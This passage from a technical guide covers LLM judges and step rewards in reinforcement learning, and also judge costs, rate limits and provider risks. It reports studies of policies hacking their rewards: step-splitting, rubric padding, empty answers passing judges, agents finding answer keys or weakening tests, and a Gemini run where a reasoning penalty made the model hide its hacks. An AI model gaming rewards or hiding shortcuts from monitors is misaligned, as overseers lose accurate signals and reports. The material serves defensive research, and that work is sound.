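The depth of exploitation is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before, and 1 if it accepts all of them. Policies tended to exploit judges with a higher initial AUC less deeply (the rank correlation was −0.69 over the 12 pairings). Within each model family, they also exploited the larger judge less deeply, but size was a poor guide across families. With the smaller policy, the depth was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge.

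Another possible explanation is that the judge's lead over the policy matters most. Wang tested this with pairings chosen in advance. The 3B Qwen judge had a larger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B Qwen judge had over the 1.5B policy, but the first pairing reached a depth of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. Choosing a very small policy therefore does not make a weak judge safe. Still, 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally.

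Accuracy during training was misleading. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the policy's sampled training answers became more accurate for a while. But when Wang checked four of these pairings at step 50, the gain came mostly from the policy giving its most common answer more consistently. With the 3B Qwen judge, the larger policy's accuracy on held-out problems rose by 23 points when it sampled its answers, but by only 3.5 points when it always chose the most likely next token.

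The wrong answers that the judges passed were ordinary fluent solutions, with no strange strings. In one, every step was correct except the final sum. These answers were also no longer than the wrong answers the judges rejected, so a length limit would not have helped.

### What changes when the judge scores steps

Wang's judges gave one verdict per answer, without writing any reasoning first. Wang sorted 220 accepted answers by their first error. In 54, it was an arithmetic slip, and a judge that checks each calculation would probably catch more such slips. In 127, it was a wrong plan, usually with a wrong operation or a missing step. Every calculation in such a solution can be right, and a missing step has no tokens to penalize, so a judge that checks only whether each step is correct in itself might pass the whole solution.

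More detailed rewards also make the judge's mistakes easier for the policy to exploit. Eight rollouts of ten steps each give 80 verdicts instead of eight, and each verdict applies to a specific piece of text. Wrongly accepting one step does less damage than wrongly accepting a whole answer, because it affects fewer tokens. But if the judge keeps accepting the same kind of bad step, training can reinforce it directly.

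A policy can also raise its reward by changing the number and size of its steps. *ScalePRM* reports that when the average step score made up 40% of the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B split simple operations into more and more steps, which raised the share that counted as correct. With another reward formula, it wrote its entire solution as one step. Without format constraints, it appended unrelated problems it had already solved. A more accurate judge would not prevent this, because the verdicts on the extra steps may all be right.

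The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy rewarded for plausible steps may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give an extreme example with trained step reward models. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on AIME competition problems, using only the step scores as rewards. The rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the researchers attribute about 43% of the reward gain to style.

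The policy's habits depended on the reward model. With Skywork's, it wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored each solution by its worst step, it avoided errors by writing short solutions with little substance. AIME problems are very hard for such a small policy, so it had little chance of earning the reward by solving them. An easier training set might have given a better result.

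Tiwari and colleagues also describe an easy test that developers could apply to a prompted judge. They paired solutions with unrelated problems and scored them again. Skywork's scores fell sharply, but Qwen's mostly stayed high. If a judge's verdicts barely change when the problem is swapped, the judge is not checking the steps against the problem.

### Rubrics with many small verdicts

Rubric-based training resembles step scoring because it also replaces one broad verdict with many narrow ones. For each question, the judge gets a list of criteria, such as facts a medical answer should mention. It checks whether the answer meets each one, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

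In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models from different companies assessed the same answers but did not affect the reward. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria and 76% of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

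Every 25 training steps, the researchers counted how many of the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit were rejected by the entire panel. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% for medicine and from 63% to 75% for science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it did not increase, staying between 15% and 28%. Agreement on ordinary answers therefore did little to predict how often GPT-4o-mini would be wrong about the improvements that training produced.

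This also hurt performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but both made similar kinds of mistakes. They credited criteria that an answer only partly met, claims it never stated, and content that was related to the criterion but did not satisfy it. Each kind accounted for roughly a third of the cases.

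The rubric was another weak point. After training with the stronger judge, frontier models using the medical rubric preferred the new policy's answers on 86% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The new answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, while under 9% rewarded avoiding a fault. A step judge asked only to look for errors has a similar gap, because it doesn't penalize correct but pointless steps like those in CAPO's overlong answers.

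### Which weaknesses a policy finds first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a policy would exploit. Their judges compared each final answer with a reference, but some also accepted answers without any mathematical content. The researchers studied 14 types of such answers and calculated the *exposure* of each:

exposure = responses per training step × share of responses of this type × share of these that the judge accepts

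With 256 responses per training step, a type that makes up 4% of responses and passes 20% of the time has an exposure of about 2, while one that makes up 0.3% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.7. The formula predicts that the policy will exploit the more common type first, even though the judge usually rejects it.

Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the prediction held in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the right type in only six of these runs, and frequency alone did worse. In the main runs, the policy never exploited a type with an exposure below 1.92. In three additional runs, however, the policy first exploited one type and then switched to another whose exposure had started between 0.89 and 1.46. High general accuracy did not prevent exploitation. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge that was right about 97.9% of its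 ordinary answers in all three runs, but exploited a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, those it had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. When most answers in a group fail, one that the judge wrongly accepts receives a large advantage. Lyu and colleagues calculate that this advantage is 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. This is a particular concern for step rewards, which are most attractive on tasks that the policy rarely solves.

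The researchers had to add examples of these answers to the policy's fine-tuning data to see any exploitation within 300 training steps. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy belonged to any of the types. Their results show which type comes to dominate once a policy already produces several, but not how often the problem arises naturally. Developers could make a similar estimate for a step judge by sorting the errors it misses in labelled steps by kind, then multiplying how often each kind occurs by how often the judge passes it.

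In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on deliberately flawed rewards, each combining a judge's score with a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise of its own answer. They recorded the score and the bonus separately, so they could tell when the policy began to collect the bonus instead of improving.

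The policy exploited the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It generally started sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers early in training, possibly because training reinforced the feature along with those answers before the bonus had much effect. This is tentative because there were only six cases.

### Penalizing what the model writes about its reasoning

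Many models write out their reasoning before they act or answer. This text helps people check what a model is doing, but only if the model keeps mentioning things they would object to. A penalty on the text can train the model to stop mentioning those things without changing what it does.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during the run. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

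If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions.

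How much this matters for step rewards depends on what the judge reads. DM-PRM's judge reads only the actions that the environment executed, so the policy gains nothing by rewording its reasoning. CAPO's judge reads the mathematical solution itself. Penalizing wrong steps makes sense when that solution is the product, as with a proof that someone will use. If people also rely on the text to learn how the model reached its answer, the penalty may make the text less informative.

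Even without such a penalty, written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model reached its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) reports that models asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X sometimes said yes both times and wrote a plausible argument for each. The rate of such contradictory arguments reached 13% for one production model but was 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with thinking enabled. A judge may therefore approve an argument that had little to do with the answer.

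OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published in March 2026, finds that frontier models have little ability to control their written reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide something on purpose. But Google's policy didn't need to do so deliberately, because training reinforced reasoning that happened not to mention the shortcut. Cheng also notes that Gemini models have more of this control than OpenAI's. It is safer to keep the reasoning out of the judge's view and score the actions or the finished solution.

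### Remedies and their limits

An outcome reward from a reliable program limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting the judge. CAPO's recommended settings keep the reward for a wrong answer below that for a correct one regardless of the judge's output, whereas Wang's judges supplied the entire reward. But an outcome reward cannot help when every rollout in a group fails, and step rewards can outweigh it, as they did when the shopping agent stopped buying.

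The program that checks the outcome may have weaknesses too. Wahi describes agents that found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true success rate was 68%. Wahi's remedies include removing access to such files and planting test cases that no honest agent can pass, so that a perfect score reveals cheating. Another rule is that a judge can never overrule a mechanical check that rejects an answer. In mathematics, for example, a calculator could mark a false sum as wrong even if the judge approved it.

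There is good evidence that using a stronger judge helps. Mahmoud and colleagues found far fewer wrong credits with the stronger judge, and Wang found shallower exploitation. Neither found complete protection, and a stronger judge can't fix a badly chosen question. Wang also cites a 2026 study by Yixin Liu and colleagues in which policies trained with judges that reason before answering scored well with an even stronger judge, partly through adversarial outputs. Even a high score from the best available judge can therefore be misleading.

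**A refreshed judge.** Developers can add newly discovered exploits to the judge's instructions or replace the judge. The closest evidence comes from four runs in which Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one type of empty answer. In two runs, they rejected the first type that the policy had exploited. This delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 training steps, after which the policy exploited another type. In the other two, they rejected the type that the judge accepted most often, which made no difference because the policy was exploiting a different type. Developers therefore have to check for exploitation again after each fix.

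A second judge from another model family catches some of the first judge's mistakes. Wang showed a Llama judge wrong answers that had exploited Qwen judges. Answers that had exploited the smallest Qwen judge gained almost nothing with the Llama judge (depths of 0.05 and −0.18). Answers that had exploited the two larger Qwen judges transferred partly (depths of 0.07 to 0.36).

But the Llama judge in this test had no influence on training. If both judges supplied the reward, training would favor errors that both miss. There may be many such errors, since GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made similar mistakes. A second judge may be more useful as an independent check on the first than as part of the reward.

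**Approval of single steps.** An agent can also exploit its reward over several actions. For example, it might weaken a test early in an episode and get a reward much later, when its faulty program passes. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early action with that later reward. *MONA* (2025) prevents this by training each action on only two things:

signal for an action = immediate reward + approval

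The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the episode. If the overseer sees no good reason to weaken the test, weakening it earns no approval, and the later reward doesn't reinforce that action. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer understands and endorses. It may therefore miss good strategies whose value the overseer doesn't recognize.

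The method does not stop the agent from misleading the overseer about a single action, though *MONA* describes this problem as easier to address. The overseer also has to approve actions based on their expected results. If a judge reads the whole episode and approves early actions because they led to a good outcome, the later reward again affects how those actions are scored.

DM-PRM and CAPO apply each step score only to its own step, much like the approval in *MONA*, but they also apply the outcome reward to every token, so they lack *MONA*'s protection. Removing the outcome reward from earlier steps would provide that protection, but those steps would lose their anchor to the outcome. The anchor is probably worth more than the protection for a mathematics policy that cannot alter the answer checker. *MONA*'s approach makes more sense for an agent that can alter the files or tests that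 determine its reward.

### Curves to watch

The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop training, so developers need at least one measure that training does not optimize. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with the weaker judge, the training reward was still at or near its highest point at the end, although the panel's scores had peaked much earlier.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes testing the policy every 20 training steps on a fixed set of questions that differ from the training tasks. The training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the answers. Developers then plot the stronger judge's score, the gap between the two scores, the share of criteria that only the training judge marks as satisfied, and the training reward. For step rewards, they could replace the criteria with steps and label a small sample by hand, because the stronger judge also makes mistakes.

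Mahmoud and colleagues' method needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have the policy write ten answers to each question, and calculate how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. These answers become more likely as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. It is useful for deciding when to stop training, but it cannot reveal a fault in the rubric. It is unknown whether the method works with step judges.

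Comparing rollouts over time also helps. Wang, Hao and colleagues gave an AI agent the training logs without the separate bonus scores, and let it compare early and late answers. It identified when exploitation began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 training steps. Two monitors that examined each stage of training in isolation missed it in three of the six, because a stylistic habit can look harmless until you see how quickly it has spread.

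The table lists the patterns that deserve attention.

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's reward and held-out accuracy both rise | The policy is learning the task | Continue, with occasional labelled samples |
| Judge's reward rises, held-out accuracy stays flat or falls | The policy is exploiting the judge or the reward formula | Read failed rollouts with high step scores |
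| Training judge's score rises, outside judge's score does not | The policy has found the training judge's misses | Label the steps on which the judges disagree |
| Both judges' scores rise, overall quality falls | The question to the judge leaves out something important | Compare answers without the rubric or step question |
| Accuracy rises for sampled answers only | The policy is repeating its favourite answers more consistently | Measure accuracy with the most likely token each time |
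| Steps become much more numerous, or shrink to one | The policy is exploiting the way the formula counts steps | Check the reward for splitting or merging the same solution |
| A necessary action becomes rare | The step credit is working against the task | Compare mean scores for each kind of action |
| More judge replies are unreadable | Unreadable replies may be earning the policy a better reward | Check what score the software assigns to them |
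| Reasoning mentions shortcuts less often | The policy has stopped taking them, or stopped mentioning them | Look for shortcuts in the actions and solutions |

A brief rise in accuracy proves little, because the hand-written rule in DM-PRM's control run also raised accuracy briefly before the collapse. If the outside measure falls at several checks in a row, developers can return to the checkpoint where it was highest, fix the judge or the formula, and retest the judge on new labelled steps before resuming training.

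## Budgeting money, compute and time

A judge that charges by the token adds this amount to the cost of a run:

cost = rollouts × calls per rollout × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The token counts are averages per call. The input is the whole request, including the policy's attempt, and the output is the reply, including any reasoning before the verdict. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens.

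### How the way of asking changes the bill

Suppose a run has 19,200 rollouts, as many as DM-PRM's household runs, but each rollout is a mathematical solution with ten steps of 70 tokens. The instructions take 400 tokens, the problem and its reference solution take another 400, and the judge writes 50 tokens about each step. A request containing the whole solution then has 1,500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, and costs 0.8 cents.

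| Way of asking Sonnet 5.5 | Cents per rollout | Whole run |
|---|---|---|
| One call for all steps | 0.80 | $154 |
| One call, reply of 20 tokens that only lists the wrong steps | 0.32 | $61 |
| One call per step | 2.87 | $551 |
| One call per step, with caching | 0.98 | $188 |
| Four replies about all steps | 3.20 | $614 |
| Four replies about all steps, with caching | 2.42 | $465 |
| One call, failed rollouts only (half of the total) | 0.40 | $77 |

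One call per step is expensive because the judge rereads the earlier steps in each call. Over n calls, it reads (n + 1) / 2 times as many solution tokens as in a single call covering the whole solution, or 5.5 times as many for ten steps and 25.5 times as many for fifty.

Caching reduces this cost. The provider stores the beginning of a prompt after processing it, then charges less when another request starts with the same text. With Sonnet 5.5, storing text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, and reading it back costs 0.05 times. The input for four replies to the same prompt therefore costs 1.25 + 3 × 0.05 = 1.4 times as much as the input for one uncached reply, instead of 4 times. The total cost falls by only a quarter because caching doesn't change the price of output.

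To benefit from caching, a request should put the instructions and the problem first, then the attempt, and the question last. The first call has to store the text before the others can read it, so calls about successive steps have to run one after another. Providers may not cache very short prompts.

If developers score only failed rollouts, they have fewer to score as the policy improves, but mistaken steps in rollouts that reach a correct answer go unpenalized. They could instead score a random sample of rollouts. The rest would then get only the outcome advantage, and a method that compares steps within a group would have a less reliable baseline.

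A cheaper model can save more than any of these changes. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs a twentieth as much as Sonnet 5.5 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, so the cost in the first row of the table would fall to about $8. The test on labelled steps can show whether such a model is accurate enough.

Prices per token can mislead when models tokenize text differently. Anthropic's *Pricing* notes that Claude models from version 4.7 on split the same text into about 30% more tokens. Sonnet 5.5 costs a third less per token than Sonnet 4.6, but only about 13% less for the same input and output text.

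### What the published systems cost

DM-PRM's decision model cost $18.46 to $19.03 per household run, or about 12 cents per iteration. Scoring took 0.8% to 1.7% of training time. The runs still finished sooner than plain GRPO runs, because an episode ends when the agent succeeds and the agents learned to succeed earlier. Fan and colleagues compared three pairs of runs, matching the training games and GPU type within each pair.

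| GPU | Hours, GRPO | Hours, GRPO with judge | Agent steps, GRPO | Agent steps, GRPO with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 69.9 | 59.9 | 778,000 | 488,000 |
| RTX A6000 | 64.1 | 59.2 | 736,000 | 481,000 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 28.5 | 24.6 | 728,000 | 473,000 |

The number of steps fell by more than a third, but the time fell by only 8% to 14%, possibly because rollouts run in parallel and an iteration can't finish until its longest episode does. Other tasks may not see any saving. In mathematics, for instance, CAPO's policies wrote longer solutions than GRPO's, so each rollout used more compute.

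Running the experiments cost far more than the judge's API calls. The runs behind DM-PRM's main results took about 1,120 GPU-hours, and pilot runs, ablations and variants took another 850. A new task may also need some of these additional runs, since the weight and baseline for the shopping task came from pilot runs.

Fan and colleagues' benchmark comparison with Claude Sonnet 5, mentioned earlier, shows what a text judge would cost. Each item is one task with all its steps.

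| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per 1,000 items | $10.7 to $27.2 | $0.06 to $0.73 |
| Median time per item | 7.3 to 10.3 seconds | 0.25 to 0.32 seconds |

Sonnet 5 only had to name the earliest wrong step, while the decision model scored every step. Some of the price difference comes from the choice of Sonnet. If Haiku 5.5 used the same number of tokens, it would cost $0.54 to $1.36 per 1,000 items, which overlaps with the decision model's cost range. Haiku's accuracy on these items is unknown.

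At the rates measured for Sonnet 5, judging 19,200 rollouts once would cost $205 to $522. Four votes per rollout without caching would cost $822 to $2,089.

An agent run may cost more than this because its episodes are longer than benchmark items. At the decision model's benchmark rates, 19,200 rollouts would cost at most $14, but the household runs cost about $19. Their episodes averaged 25 steps, and the longer ones needed several requests that each repeated the log. Software agents produce much longer logs. Episodes in the software-engineering setup mentioned in the first section average 131,000 tokens, and reading one of that length with Sonnet 5.5 costs 26 cents. Reading 19,200 of them would cost about $5,000, excluding the judge's output. Haiku 5.5 would cost about $1,260 at its rate for prompts over 100,000 tokens, which is five times its rate for shorter prompts.

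### Running the judge on local hardware

Developers who run an open model themselves pay for computation instead of tokens. Cao and colleagues plotted toxicity against the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and RELC did better than PPO with the same amount of computation. But in this experiment Llama 2 7B judged its own short outputs, so the judge was no larger than the policy.

A 72-billion-parameter judge changes how compute is split between the judge and the policy. A common rule of thumb is 2 operations per parameter for each token a model reads or writes, and 6 for each token it trains on. The next table applies this rule to a 7-billion-parameter policy and the ten-step solutions above. It assumes that the judge writes four replies per solution, as in CAPO, and that training goes over each solution four times, which is how CAPO's settings appear to work.

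| Work for one rollout | Calculation | Trillion operations |
|---|---|---|
| Policy writes the solution | 2 × 7 billion × 700 | 10 |
| Frozen starting policy reads it | 2 × 7 billion × 700 | 10 |
| Policy trains on it four times | 4 × 6 × 7 billion × 700 | 118 |
| Judge reads the request once | 2 × 72 billion × 1,500 | 216 |
| Judge writes four replies of 500 tokens | 4 × 2 × 72 billion × 500 | 288 |

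The judge needs 504 trillion operations and everything else about 137 trillion, so adding the judge multiplies the total by 4.7. The length of the replies has the largest effect. The judge would need 1.7 times as much computation as the rest of the training if each reply were a 20-token list, and about ten times as much if each reached CAPO's limit of 2,048 tokens. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the overhead but call a single pass over all steps an efficient way to get detailed feedback. A single pass does take less computation than one call per step, but it still takes much more than plain GRPO.

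For its largest policy, CAPO used 9,800 problems with 16 rollouts each, so one pass produces 156,800 rollouts. If a GPU performs 200 trillion useful operations per second, the judge needs about 110 GPU-hours to process them. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that costs $330, compared with about $3,800 for four cached replies from Sonnet 5.5. The real difference would be smaller, because GPUs usually run less efficiently when generating text than when training.

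A local judge also takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 144 GB for its weights alone, so it has to be spread over several GPUs. Renting four of them for a 60-hour run would cost $720, however much of that time they sat idle between batches of rollouts. Xie and colleagues suggest using a commercial service when local memory is short.

### Comparison with labels and a trained reward model

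A trained step reward model moves most of the cost to the start of the project. The table shows the estimated price of labels for 5,000 ten-step solutions, assuming a qualified person earns $50 an hour and needs ten minutes per solution. The GPU assumptions are the same as above.

| Source of labels | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| One person per solution | $41,700 |
| Sonnet 5.5, eight replies per solution, at the batch price | $160 |
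| Eight continuations from every step by a 7-billion-parameter model | $7 |

Requests that can wait can be sent in a batch at half the normal price. Batching suits labelling, but a training run would have to pause until the results came back.

Training a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these labels would take less than one GPU-hour for three passes over 5,000 solutions of 800 tokens each, including the problem. The trained model uses about 11 trillion operations to score a rollout, compared with 504 trillion for the 72-billion-parameter judge.

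On these assumptions, $160 of labels from Sonnet 5.5 would cost less than having it write four replies per rollout in a single run. But 5,000 solutions may be too few to train an accurate reward model, and later policies will need new labels. A prompted judge is still cheaper for a single run with short replies.

Both approaches need human labels for testing. If two people each label 150 solutions, the test costs about $2,500 at the same wage. That is over 100 times what DM-PRM paid to score a household run, and more than any run in the first table cost. For a small project, checking the judge may be the largest expense.

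### Waiting time and rate limits

In most setups, training cannot update the policy until the judge has scored the batch. If a judge takes ten seconds per rollout and handles 128 rollouts one at a time, scoring adds 21 minutes to each iteration. Over 150 iterations, that is 53 hours, which almost doubles the length of a 59-hour run. If the software sends all 128 requests at once, the wait drops to about ten seconds, plus any extra delay from the slowest reply. Sending each rollout to the judge as soon as it finishes, while others are still running, can shorten the wait further.

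Providers limit how quickly customers can send requests. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests, 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens per minute for Sonnet 5.5, though new customers may start with lower limits. Four 500-token replies for each of 128 solutions would total 256,000 output tokens, which is within the limit for one minute. With 1,024 solutions, the total would be about 2 million, so scoring a batch would take at least five minutes. The highest standard tier allows five times as many tokens per minute.

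A reinforcement learning run can exceed rate limits even if its average use is low, because it tends to send no requests while the policy generates text or trains, then hundreds within seconds. Anthropic may enforce a per-minute limit over shorter intervals, and it restricts how quickly a customer's use can grow. It advises customers to start slowly and spread requests evenly. Caching also helps, because text read from the cache does not count towards the input limits.

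Anthropic's monthly spending cap can stop a run. The cap is $500 in the lowest tier, $1,000 in the next and $200,000 in the highest standard tier. The upper estimate for a single vote per rollout, $522, exceeds the lowest cap. Once a customer reaches the cap, Anthropic pauses access until the start of the next month unless the customer obtains a higher limit. The error has the same general type as an ordinary rate limit, so software that keeps retrying could leave rented GPUs idle for weeks. The software should read the detailed error code and, if the cap has been reached, save a checkpoint and stop.

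### Depending on a provider

A hosted judge can also change or disappear. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. That is enough time to finish a run of a few days, but it may not be enough for a long project. Make, an automation service, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 would fail after that date. Anyone who had trained a policy in May with one of these models as the judge and wanted to train a comparison in July would have needed another platform that still offered the model, or a new judge for both runs.

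When a provider updates a model without changing its name, the change is hard to notice because requests keep working while the rewards shift. Cao and colleagues identify their hosted judge only as gpt-3.5-turbo, a name OpenAI used for several versions. Fan and colleagues give a version number, Jev 1.13, but nobody outside the company that provides the model can keep a copy of it. Everything else needed to repeat their experiments is public.

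Developers can request a fixed version if the provider offers one, and record which version answered each request. They can also send the judge the same few hundred labelled steps every day. If its verdicts suddenly change more than usual, the run should pause until someone has repeated the accuracy test. A downloaded model stays the same as long as the developers keep its files and the software that runs it.

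Developers also need permission to train on the judge's verdicts. Commercial providers often forbid customers to use a model's output to develop competing models. Step numbers and probabilities are also output, so this rule may apply even if the policy never sees any text from the judge. Whether a shopping agent competes with a general-purpose chat model depends on the contract, and getting an answer in writing before training starts is safer. Licences for downloadable models can include similar conditions.
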